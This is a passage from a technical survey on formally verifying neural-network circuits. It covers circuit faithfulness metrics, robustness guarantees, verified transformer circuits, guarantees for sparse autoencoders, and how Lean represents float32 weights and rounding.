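Suppose instead that a second component always adds 0.6 to the adding cell's output, and that the next layer counts the carry as 1 when the total exceeds 1.1. The totals for the four sums are 0.6, 0.6206, 1.6506 and 1.6908, so the network gets every carry right. If a researcher extracts the cell and sets the second component to zero, the totals are at most 1.0908 and the researcher reads every carry as 0. Setting the component to its mean, 0.6, changes nothing, so the extracted circuit gets every carry right. Any replacement value above 0.0494 and up to 1.0794 gives the correct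 carries, and zero is just below that range.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such choices matter for published circuits in language models. Their main case is a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". The circuit's score is the percentage of the full model's preference for Mary over John that remains after the rest of the model has been replaced:

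$$100 \times \frac{F_{\text{Mary}} - F_{\text{John}}}{M_{\text{Mary}} - M_{\text{John}}}$$

Here M stands for the full model's scores and F for its scores when everything outside the circuit is replaced. The replacement can be zeros, random noise, a mean over many sentences, or the values from a run on a similar sentence with three different names. The last two keep the model closer to its normal range than zeros or noise do, but they also preserve whatever the sentences have in common. The replaced components can then still supply the sentence's general grammar, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

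A researcher also has to choose whether to replace a component's entire output or only what it sends along particular edges. The people who found the GPT-2 circuit described it by its edges but tested it by replacing whole components. Another method is to run the model on an altered sentence and restore only the circuit's activations from the original, but the original signal can then leak through edges outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices. In their own tests, apparently minor changes of method often changed the scores significantly. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on how the researcher removes everything else, so a theorem about a circuit needs to state the replacement values as well as the domain.

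### Guarantees for every value in a range

One way to avoid choosing a single replacement value is to prove the result for all plausible ones. In the example above, if the second component's output varied between 0.3 and 0.9, the cell would pass for every value in that range. Hadad and colleagues do this for trained image networks. They define two guarantees, which can be written with a tolerance τ as

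$$\text{input robustness:}\quad \forall z \in Z:\ \lVert f_C(z \mid a) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \tau$$

$$\text{patching robustness:}\quad \forall z \in Z:\ \lVert f_C(x \mid h(z)) - f_G(x)\rVert \le \tau$$

Z is a continuous region around some images, in which each pixel may change slightly. Input robustness varies the image while keeping the replacement values a fixed. In patching robustness, the image x stays fixed and the replacements vary over h(z), the activations of the removed components when the full network runs on z.

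A network verifier normally checks one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than τ. For patching robustness, each half receives its own image, and the full network's activations on its image, z, stand in for the components left out of the circuit. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's output. If these bounds are too loose for a proof, it splits the problem into cases and tries again. Each query has a 45-second limit, and no proof assistant checks the results.

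The networks are small. The one for handwritten digits (MNIST) has 31 neurons and 10,479 trainable parameters. In the others, the researchers kept or removed whole convolutional filters (small pattern detectors applied across the image). There were 72 filters for small photographs (CIFAR-10), 48 for traffic signs (GTSRB) and 8 for a network that reads runway images for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The earlier table gave the results for input robustness, and the next one gives those for patching robustness. For the patching results, the researchers found circuits using zeros, means or the verifier, then checked all of them over the full range of replacements.

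| Dataset | Found with zeros: share that hold | Found with means: share that hold | Average size: zeros / means / verifier | Seconds with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 715 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 176 |

Means did no better than zeros overall, although researchers usually consider them more principled. The verified circuits are about the same size as the others, and smaller for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 circuits keep about 65 of the 72 filters. The input-robustness experiment produced CIFAR-10 circuits of only 16.5 filters with zeros, so its settings must have been different, and the sizes in the two tables can't be compared.

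The tolerance matters a lot when interpreting the input-robustness results. For the three classification tasks, the guarantee covers only the correct class's score, which may differ between circuit and network by up to 2.0 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5.0 for GTSRB. The other classes' scores may differ by any amount, so a circuit that passes can still predict the wrong class. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition closer to decoded equality, in which the correct class had to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Under this condition, verified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, down from 15.8 under the original one, and 73% of the circuits found by sampling passed, up from 19%.

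### Small circuits and unique circuits

It would be natural to hope that the smallest faithful circuit is the one the network really uses. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "smallest" with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Its output is the XOR of the components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

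The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

| Level | Requirement on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some single component breaks it | all six components |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
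| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

(For the quasi-minimal level, the paper's own example is v₁ to v₅, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal as well.)

Stronger levels of minimality generally require more checks. With n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n checks. Going through the components repeatedly until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but may take on the order of n² checks. Neither method finds groups of components that cancel out. For example, in a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, removing one ReLU term breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the output unchanged.

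If adding components to a faithful circuit never made it unfaithful, a single greedy pass would be enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components is safe in this way when a circuit must have both guarantees, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs could also be produced by a single input. The last condition is hard to meet, since it fails if even two neurons always have the same value as each other, because a mixture could give them different values.

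The strongest level uses blocking sets, which are groups of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. The smallest selection of components that includes at least one member of every blocking set therefore gives a lower limit on circuit size. In experiments on MNIST, the search covered blocking sets of up to three neurons, and some of the greedy circuits matched the limit.

Even so, the circuit need not be unique. In the toy network, v₁ alone is one circuit, and v₂ and v₄ together are another. They share no components, both are faithful on every input, and nothing can be removed from either. The first reads x₂ directly, while the second reconstructs it from x₁ and an XOR. The full network runs both, so at this level neither can be singled out as the network's own computation.

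### A verified circuit in a modified transformer

Transformers are harder to verify than these image networks. Attention multiplies computed values together, so splitting the problem into linear cases no longer works, and the normalisation layers divide by a number that depends on the input. Neel Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (July 2026 version) tries to prove four properties of a transformer circuit over a stated list of prompts.

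| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Projected functional equivalence | on every prompt, the circuit and a reference program choose the same candidate token |
| Edge necessity | for each edge, deleting it changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Task-relevant invariance | prompts that differ only in ways declared irrelevant get the same choice |
| Final-residual robustness | the choice survives any change of up to ε in each coordinate of the vector from which the model reads its output |

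Invariance adds nothing to equivalence if the reference program already ignores the irrelevant differences. The robustness property has a simple form when no normalisation layer comes between the vector and the output. Let m be the winning candidate's lead over a rival, and let u and w be the weights that produce their scores. A change of ε in every coordinate can reduce the lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between u and w, so the choice is safe as long as

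$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\lVert u - w\rVert_1}$$

None of the four properties compares the circuit with the network it came from. The paper treats faithfulness as a separate condition.

Somani began with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, trained on two tasks with 128 possible inputs each. One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and the other was to close a square or curly bracket. The quote circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit had six. An SMT solver verified all four properties for both circuits, with ε = 0.01. Running all 128 inputs would have been enough to check equivalence, but robustness covers infinitely many changes and so requires a proof. In a retrained model of the same design, the solver could not prove robustness for half of the inputs to each task, but it found no violations. The proof method failed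 whenever a small change crossed from one linear piece of the normalisation layer to another, and removing normalisation solved the problem.

The larger model has the dimensions of GPT-2 small, with piecewise-linear replacements for some of its functions. Somani removed its 25 normalisation layers, which raised the loss by only 0.0087, then looked for circuits for the same two tasks. In each round, Somani tested the circuits on prompts that had not been used to find them.

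| Prompts used to find the circuits | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the last round, the quote circuit had 17 edges and made one mistake. The bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it had 340 edges and kept all 144 attention heads, so it was effectively the whole network. Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so the difference seems to come from how this model spreads the two computations over its parts, not from the difficulty of the tasks.

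At this point there was no small, exact circuit to verify, and the attention products in a model 768 numbers wide would have made the solver's formulas intractable anyway. Somani therefore changed the model. In two attention heads that the quote circuit used, a short program now selects which earlier token to read, based only on token identities and positions. The selection is fixed for a given prompt, so the rest of each head is linear.

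Installing the programs did not make the model depend on them. After further training of the whole model, its answers were all correct, but removing both programs left them unchanged. Somani also tested the model from before any program was installed. With the two original heads set to zero, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 quote prompts correctly. With the entire selected circuit removed, it answered 710 correctly, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. The model could therefore usually close the quotation without these two heads. A theorem about a circuit built on them could be true and still not describe how the model answers correctly when they are removed.

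To stop training from creating further detours, Somani froze every parameter outside the program heads and trained only the linear maps inside them. With the program heads removed, the model is then identical before and after training, so any detour that remains must have been there already. The old one did remain, and removing both program heads still left 1,256 correct answers. One of the heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit of three edges:

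embedding → first MLP layer → program head → output

All four properties hold for this circuit on the 1,280 listed prompts. It tolerates changes of at least 0.015 in every coordinate of the final vector. Deleting any edge changes the answer on exactly 640 prompts, but this is expected of a chain. Cutting it anywhere makes the output independent of the prompt, and half of the prompts need a single quotation mark while the other half need a double one. Each edge can also be necessary in the circuit despite the detour in the full model, because the test deletes edges only from the circuit.

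The check took 67 seconds. For each prompt, a program computed the circuit's scores in exact fractions and compared them, so the solver didn't need to search. The check didn't use a proof assistant and so didn't produce a kernel-checked theorem. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the checking program and the export of the weights. The full modified model also chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts, but this was measured in ordinary rounded arithmetic.

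The result applies to a model without normalisation layers, in which a program replaces learned attention and the maps around that program have been retrained. Somani does not claim that the original attention head followed the same rule, or that the circuit works on prompts outside the list, and the solver found one where it fails. These limits may be acceptable to someone willing to run the modified model, since its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose only from 24.7 to 25.6. The 1,256 figure is probably the most informative for someone who wants to know how the original model closes its quotation marks.

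The paper also describes a method that leaves the original circuit unchanged. This method appears to come from an earlier project, Symbolic Circuit Distillation, whose code Somani lists with the release. It trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit, searches for a short program that fits the circuit's behaviour, and uses a solver to look for an input on which the program and the imitation disagree. Somani applied it to the quote and bracket circuits of Gao and colleagues. Both programs agreed with all the examples used to find them, but the solver confirmed only the bracket program, over a bounded domain, and found a counterexample to the quote program. The proof is about the imitation, so it applies to the circuit only to the extent that the two have been compared on every input in the domain.

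### When researchers trace circuits through a stand-in

Imitations are common in work on large language models, where researchers often trace circuits through the sparse stand-ins that Ladner and Althoff study. The units of such a substitute, called features, are easier to name than the layer's own neurons. Ladner and Althoff cover two kinds. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector h that passes between layers, and a transcoder imitates the MLP layer. Both have the form

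$$S(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where φ is ReLU or a similar function that leaves most features at zero. For a transcoder, faithfulness with tolerance τ over a set H of vectors means that no coordinate is off by more than τ:

$$\forall h \in H:\quad \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - S(h)\rVert_\infty \le \tau$$

Their verifier replaces each curved or kinked function with a straight line plus an error interval. For example, the adding cell's first unit computes ReLU(s − 0.98). When s is between 0.9 and 1.1, the input z = s − 0.98 is between −0.08 and 0.12, and ReLU(z) is between 0.6z and 0.6z + 0.048. Replacing every unit this way turns the difference between the layer and its substitute into a linear function plus an interval, which is easy to bound. The bound is never smaller than the true difference, but it may be much larger.

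The paper has one formal result, a proposition with two parts. Under the soundness part, if H is a box (each coordinate varies independently between two limits), any bound τ the algorithm reports holds everywhere in the box. The other part limits the algorithm's running time and memory. The soundness proof assumes that the existing verifier, a MATLAB toolbox named CORA, is sound. Lean 4 checks the steps that Ladner and Althoff add to CORA, such as the shortcut that avoids building very large sets for the substitute's many features. It does not check the soundness of CORA, the running-time analysis or the experimental numbers.

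Ladner and Althoff paraphrased sentences, recorded the vectors at a chosen word, and drew the smallest box around them. They then searched the box for the point that most changed the substitute's twenty strongest features. They measured the overlap between the old and new features as the number in common divided by the number that appear in either set. Across five families of language models, the average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 when the paraphrases replaced a single word with a synonym, and from 0.13 to 0.54 when they rewrote the whole sentence.

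These figures probably overstate the instability under real paraphrases, since a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. In the paper's lead example, a request to "culture a sample", four biology-related features disappear from the top eight. The paper presents this as the effect of changing "someone" to "somebody", but the new top eight comes from a point that the search found inside the box. Some of the instability also comes from the language model. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful substitute should change with it.

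Training the substitute with the verifier's bound as part of the objective cut the guaranteed error by about 90% for the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 6, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. Even so, only two or three of the top twenty features were guaranteed to stay in the top twenty throughout the box. Whether such training helps also depends on the size of the box. When Ladner and Althoff let every coordinate vary by 0.1, similar training reduced the median bound from 320 to 95, but at 0.01 it increased the bound from 11 to 30.

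The guarantees also cover only single layers. Extending them to the whole model would require all of each block's possible outputs to fit inside the box assumed for the next block. Ladner and Althoff report that their box at layer 6 is about five times too small for this.

The title *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* overstates what the paper's experiments show, because they test substitutes for a network, not circuits cut directly from it. A large error in some coordinate may also have no effect on the answer, and the paper does not test whether the substitute and the network give the same decoded answers on a task. Still, a proof that a circuit traced through a substitute meets its specification applies only to the substitute, and current bounds are too weak to extend it to the model.

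The more favourable results come from much smaller domains. Somani's circuit tolerates a change of about 0.02 per coordinate on a typical prompt, whereas the typical box of paraphrases at GPT-2's layer 6 extends 0.69 from its centre in its widest direction. The layers and models differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide to scale. Hadad and colleagues make a cleaner comparison within a single network. Their verified circuits averaged 14.5 of the 31 neurons when each MNIST pixel could vary by 0.005, and 28.75 when it could vary by 0.05. At 0.05, none of the circuits found by sampling held throughout the region.

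## Representing the weights and their arithmetic in a proof assistant

Proving something about a circuit in Lean requires first copying the circuit into Lean as a definition. The copy can differ from the original network without causing an error message. Whoever writes the definition also has to choose whether its arithmetic includes the running network's rounding.

### From a weight file to a definition

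A weight file for the adding cell would contain seven numbers. The two hidden units have weights of 1 and constants of −0.98 and −2.02, and the output has weights of 1.03 and −1.01 and a constant of 0. Deep-learning software often stores such numbers in float32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. Every finite float32 number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two. A float32 file would therefore store 1.03 as the nearest such number, 4,320,133/4,194,304, or about 1.02999997. A careful export program writes out that fraction, because writing "1.03" would change the weight, though the change is harmless for this cell.

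The file stores each matrix as one long list, together with its shape, and the program that reads it must use the right order. PyTorch's standard linear layer keeps one row of weights per output, but a widely used version of GPT-2 keeps one row per input. *TorchLean* makes the shape of every tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions) part of its type, so Lean rejects a multiplication whose sizes don't match. This catches many mistakes, but it misses a transposed square matrix, such as one of the 768 by 768 matrices in GPT-2 small, because transposing it doesn't change its type. Running the original and the copy on a few inputs would expose that error quickly.

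The operations need definitions too. In *TorchLean*, a linear layer with weights W and constants b is

$$\mathrm{Linear}(x)_i = b_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

The list of operations usually comes from an export program, which can introduce errors. Some exporters run the network once and record the operations it performs. If the network's code branches on its input, the recording contains only the branch taken in that run.

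A hash can link the finished definition to the file. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digits. If the Lean project records the hash, anyone can confirm that their copy of the file is the one the definition came from. The hash does not show that the import program read the file correctly, since the project could record the right hash even if the definition contained a transposed matrix. A stricter method puts the file's bytes into Lean along with a parser written in Lean, so that the theorem is about whatever the parser returns for those bytes. A very simple program can do the one remaining check, that the bytes in Lean match the file.

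### The adding cell in different kinds of number

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the decimals in the adding cell can be cleared. Ten thousand times the trained output is

$$103\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(100s-98) - 101\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(100s-202)$$

and the threshold of 0.5 becomes 5,000. The four sums give 0, 206, 10,506 and 10,908. In Lean, the definition and the statement to prove could be:

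```
def relu (x : Int) : Int := max 0 x

def carryInt (s : Int) : Int :=
  103 * relu (100 * s - 98) - 101 * relu (100 * s - 202)

theorem carryInt_correct :
  ∀ s : Fin 4, carryInt s.val > 5000 ↔ s.val ≥ 2
```

This version is exact for the decimal weights. The float32 weights in the file need a scale of 2⁴³ instead of 10,000, which gives

$$4320133\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2097152\,s-2055209) - 4236247\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2097152\,s-4236247)$$

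compared with 2⁴². The carries are the same, and at s = 1 the output falls from 0.0206 to about 0.02059998. The formula is uglier, but it describes the numbers that the computer loads.

| Kind of number | What the kernel can do with the cell | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | compute and compare all four outputs | someone has to choose the scale and prove that it changes nothing |
| Rationals | compute and compare all four outputs | the fractions get longer with every layer |
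| Reals | check a proof about the outputs | there is no general way to compute a comparison |
| Lean's built-in Float32 | nothing | the kernel has no definition of the operations |
| Float32 defined bit by bit | compute the outputs, with rounding | computation is slow, and the hardware has to match the definition |

Lean's mathematical library constructs a real number from an infinite sequence of rationals that get closer together. No procedure can always decide whether two such numbers are equal, so comparing them requires a proof. For this cell the proof is short, because every number is rational. The real numbers are most useful for general theorems and calculus.

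Programs can compute quickly with Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, but outside code carries out the operations, so the kernel can't verify the results. Eric Vergo ran into this problem with a digit-recognition network he wrote entirely in Lean. As he explains in *Theorem Proving for Machine Learning* (2026), a forum thread that the user GasStationManager started, the network reaches about 93% accuracy, but his proofs cover an abstract version over the reals, not the floating-point code that runs.

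### Softmax and layer normalisation

ReLU turns a fraction into a fraction, and a proof about it needs only the sign of its input. Transformers also use softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{norm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\eta}}$$

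Here μ is the average of the list, σ² is its variance and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both functions can turn simple fractions into irrational numbers. Softmax of the scores 1 and 0 gives e/(e + 1) for the first score. With η set to zero, normalising the list 0, 0, 1 gives √2 for the last entry. The kernel can't compute with these values as fractions, so a proof has to use upper and lower bounds, and the gap between them tends to grow from layer to layer.

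A proof about which output score is highest can sometimes avoid the functions. A softmax at the end of a network never changes which score is highest. Layer normalisation divides every entry by the same positive number, so the division doesn't change the highest score's position if the output layer comes straight after it and no constants are added. Neither shortcut works in the middle of a network. Attention multiplies softmax weights by other values and adds up the products, so the exact size of each weight matters.

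Rounding is harder to specify for the exponential than for basic arithmetic. The IEEE 754 floating-point standard specifies exactly what addition, multiplication, division and square roots should return, but it leaves functions such as eˣ to software libraries, so two machines can follow the standard and still disagree about eˣ. When the true value lies extremely close to the midpoint between two float32 numbers, finding the correctly rounded answer can take a lot of extra precision. *TorchLean* defines its own fixed versions of the exponential and logarithm. It passes some other functions to Lean's built-in numbers and can get guaranteed bounds from an outside library, Arb, but both add something that the user has to trust.

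Two formulas for softmax can also agree over the reals and differ in float32. For scores of 100 and 99, the formula above first computes e¹⁰⁰, which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The largest float32 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the result overflows to infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Most software avoids this by first subtracting the highest score from every score. A definition over the reals would hide the difference between the two formulas, but a float32 definition in Lean has to use the same one as the software.

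### Rounding errors and the order of addition

The adding cell can tolerate a lot of rounding. Its smallest margin is 0.4794, at s = 1, so if the total rounding error on every input is below that, all four carries stay the same. The proof must still establish that the error is that small whatever order the software adds the terms in.

The order of additions matters because float32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but only the even ones from there to 2²⁵. Suppose a program adds 16,777,216, 1 and 1 from left to right. The first addition should give 16,777,217, which float32 cannot represent, and the rounding rule for ties returns 16,777,216. The second addition rounds the same way, so the total is still 16,777,216. Adding the two 1s first gives the correct total, 16,777,218. Graphics cards split long sums into groups and add the groups in parallel, and the grouping can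 depend on the library, the hardware and sometimes the timing.

*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book about proving that training code computes the right gradients, compares the losses from running the same training step through two independent compilers. The losses differed by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a simple digit-recognition network and by about 10⁻⁴ for a network with batch normalisation, which averages over about 100,000 numbers at a time. The book attributes the larger difference to the compilers adding the numbers in different orders.

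### When float32 arithmetic is exact

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, give a condition under which the order of addition makes no difference because no rounding occurs at all. Consider a unit that computes

$$z = \sum_j W_j x_j + b$$

Every float32 number is a whole number times a power of two. Suppose that the inputs are whole multiples of 2⁻ᵖ and the weights are whole multiples of 2⁻ᵠ. Each product is then a whole multiple of 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺ᵠ⁾, and this unit can be made small enough to express the constant b as well. With hats marking the whole numbers, Theorem 1 requires

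$$M = \sum_j |\hat W_j \hat x_j| + |\hat b| \;\le\; 2^{24}$$

for every unit and every input in a finite domain. The exponent p + q must also be between −103 and 149, which keeps the numbers inside float32's range. Under these conditions the float32 network gives exactly the same results as unrounded arithmetic, whatever the order of addition.

Each product is a whole number of at most 2²⁴ in the chosen unit, so float32 can represent it exactly. The same is true of any partial sum of the terms, in any order, because its size is at most M. Rounding therefore leaves these values unchanged. ReLU doesn't round, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the same argument applies to every layer.

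The condition has to limit the sum of the absolute values because a small final sum doesn't guarantee an exact result. The numbers 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ add up to 1, but adding them from left to right in float32 gives 0. The theorem also assumes that every multiplication and addition uses float32 or a wider format and rounds to the nearest value. Some common settings violate this, including 16-bit arithmetic, the TF32 mode of Nvidia chips (which reduces the precision of numbers before multiplying them), and some fast convolution methods.

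If the theorem applies, running the network in float32 on every input in the domain proves how it behaves under exact arithmetic. When the domain has too many inputs to run them all, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use other arguments. They certified 12 of 15 networks as correct on a stated domain. Five of those 12 show the range of methods.

| Network's task | Domain | Method | Largest M |
|---|---|---|---|
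| Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers | 327,680 inputs | run every input | 1,279 |
| Day of the week | all dates from 1600 to 2399 | run every input | about 1,300,000 |
| Checksum on card numbers | all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits | follow 145 reachable internal states | 44,405 |
| Validity of a sudoku | all 9⁸¹ filled grids | compare the weights with a pattern, then count | 2,435 |
| Check in chess | boards with one white king and the kings apart | an SMT proof for each king square | 78,085 |

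A language model set the weights of these networks without training, by writing a Python program from a plain-language specification. The program for the day of the week had a 4 where it needed a 5, which made the answer for every date wrong by one day. The researchers corrected that number and then certified the network. In a second test, separate sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks for 30 new specifications, and 25 of them were certified exact on the first attempt. The other five computed taxes and were within 11 cents at every whole-dollar amount tested.

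When Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered single weights, the certificates correctly classified every altered network, while tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 alterations that made a network wrong. None of this is kernel-checked, because Python programs and the solver Z3 ran the checks and the paper proves Theorem 1 in ordinary mathematical prose. The theorem looks easy to formalise.

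### Applying the condition to trained weights

Theorem 1 suits written networks because their weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. Training produces weights that use all 24 binary digits, and the product of two such numbers can need 48. For example, with the weights from the file, the adding cell's hidden layer meets the condition because its largest M is 10,527,703. But at the output, M reaches about 2.7 × 10¹³ when s = 3, which is 1.6 million times the limit.

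One remedy is to round the weights to the nearest sixty-fourth, so that 1.03, 0.98, 1.01 and 2.02 become 66/64, 63/64, 65/64 and 129/64. The rounded cell still gives all four carries correctly, and its largest M is 12,609, so float32 computes it exactly in any order. However, the proof then applies to the rounded cell and not the original, so it is only useful to someone willing to run the rounded version.

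The other remedy is to keep the weights and limit the rounding error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a standard bound from numerical analysis for this. If a unit adds n terms, counting its constant as one, and its inputs are exact, then its float32 result differs from the exact one by at most

$$\gamma_n\Big(\sum_j |W_j x_j| + |b|\Big), \qquad \gamma_n = \frac{n\,2^{-24}}{1-n\,2^{-24}}$$

in any order of addition, as long as nothing overflows or becomes too small to represent normally. For later layers, the bound adds the errors carried forward from earlier ones. The adding cell's hidden layer is exact and its output has n = 3. The sum in brackets is largest at s = 3, where it is 3.0704, so the error is at most about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. The smallest margin is over 800,000 times larger, so float32 rounding cannot change a carry.

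The same bound covers a network that reads Roman numerals and has weights such as 0.01. Its total error is at most 0.0088 on every numeral from 1 to 3,999, and the error would have to reach 0.5 to change the answer. The guarantee is weaker for a network that computes the 2024 US income tax. In exact arithmetic, that network is within about 2 cents of the correct tax for incomes up to $2 million, but the guaranteed error bound for float32, with additions in any order, is $1.90. Most of the increase comes from a step that subtracts 30 and later adds it back. The network measures income in units of $100,000, so this step combines small amounts with numbers around $3 million. With the order of addition that PyTorch happened to use, the error was at most 18 cents at every whole-dollar income.

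### One definition for execution and proof

*TorchLean* uses a single definition for the network that runs and the network that people analyse, to close the semantic gap between them. A user writes the network as a Lean program without fixing the number type. The program becomes a graph whose nodes are operations such as "linear" or "ReLU", each with one definition. With real numbers, the graph is a mathematical function that users can prove theorems about. With rounded numbers it can run, and with intervals it gives bounds on the outputs. For a restricted class of feed-forward programs, a Lean proof shows that the original program and the graph always return the same result or fail with the same error. A proof for arbitrary programs is future work.

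*TorchLean* has two models of float32. The first defines the arithmetic bit by bit, including infinities, NaN, and the separate values +0 and −0, so Lean can run it. The second computes each operation in the real numbers and then rounds, which makes it easier to prove error bounds. A theorem connects the two:

$$\mathrm{toReal}(x \circledast y) = \mathrm{Round}_{32}\big(\mathrm{toReal}(x) * \mathrm{toReal}(y)\big)$$

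Here ⊛ is the bit-level operation and * is the corresponding operation on real numbers. The theorem covers addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, minimum and maximum, provided no result overflows or becomes NaN. An error bound proved in the second model therefore also holds in the first.

The bit-level model is slow. In one experiment, a search step for a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in the model. *TorchLean* can call faster GPU code, but the proofs don't cover that code. A theorem about the hardware therefore needs an explicit assumption that the hardware's results match the bit-level model, including its order of addition.

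Some of the reported results need careful reading for the same reason. A Lean program recalculated the bounds for 30 standard questions about the robustness of digit-recognition networks and confirmed 6 of the 30. The paper describes these as "Lean-verified", but the program used Lean's fast built-in numbers, so the kernel did not check the calculation. The paper also states that FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention in blocks, equals ordinary attention. However, its sketch of the Lean code defines FlashAttention as a call to ordinary attention and ignores the blocks, so the equality holds by definition and does not show whether the GPU code handles the blocks correctly.

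### Generating the code from Lean

*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* works in the opposite direction: it starts with a description in Lean and prints the code that runs. Its theorems are mostly about gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights. The calculation is stored as a small tree, with one node for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. One function gives the mathematical meaning of the tree, and a "bridge theorem" proves that this meaning equals the correct derivative:

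$$[\![\text{tree}]\!](dy) = \text{derivative}(dy)$$

where dy is the gradient arriving from the next layer. A printer then goes through the same tree and writes one instruction per node in StableHLO, a text format for tensor operations. A compiler called IREE turns the text into GPU code. For a ReLU, the theorem requires that no input be exactly zero, because the derivative doesn't exist there.

Importing a network can introduce mistakes in reading the file or translating its operations, while generating code can introduce them in the printer or the compiler. The book lists the printer and compiler as trusted, along with the step from real numbers to float32, and notes that the printer can't be proved correct because StableHLO has no formal definition. The project tests the output instead, and the GPU's results match an independent calculation to about 10⁻⁶. Generating code this way could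 also connect a circuit to running code if someone proved that the tree meets the circuit's specification. It would not help with a network that already runs in other software unless its owner switched to the generated code.

The book also proves bounds on float32 error for a digit-recognition network that reaches 97.8% accuracy. The theorems assume only that each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, and they hold for any order of addition. For softmax, they also assume a bound on the exponential's error, which the project estimates by experiment. The theorems guarantee that no output score is off by more than 5,100, though the largest error measured was 0.000016.

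The number is this large because the theorem uses only the fact that no weight is larger than 0.6. The network has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 units. If every pixel were 1 and every weight 0.6, the values would grow by a factor of 470 in the first layer and 307 in each of the next two, reaching about 44 million. The relative error after three layers of long sums is about one part in ten thousand, so a rough estimate of the absolute error is nearly 5,000. No real image produces anything like this, because most of the positive and negative terms cancel. The limits for the Roman numerals are much tighter because Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated them separately for each numeral, using the values that occur in the network.

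## How a proof assistant's kernel checks a finite set of inputs

Lean can prove the adding cell correct by computing all eight cases. In the theorem below, `carryInt` is the integer form of the cell, whose threshold is 5,000. The specification gives a carry of 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1.

```
def cell (a b c : Bool) : Bool :=
  carryInt (a.toNat + b.toNat + c.toNat) > 5000

def spec (a b c : Bool) : Bool :=
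  (a && b) || (a && c) || (b && c)

theorem cell_correct :
    ∀ a b c : Bool, cell a b c = spec a b c := by
  decide
```

`Bool` is the type with the values true and false, `toNat` converts them to 1 and 0, and `&&` and `||` mean "and" and "or". The entire proof is the last word, `decide`.

### From a tactic to eight computations

The `decide` tactic proves a statement using a decision procedure, a function that computes whether the statement is true and returns a proof or a disproof. Lean assembles this function from parts in its library. The part for "for every Boolean value" tries both values, and the part for an equality between Booleans compares the two sides. The theorem contains three "for every" quantifiers, so the procedure covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

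The tactic then produces a proof term, which apart from some details is

```
of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true)
```

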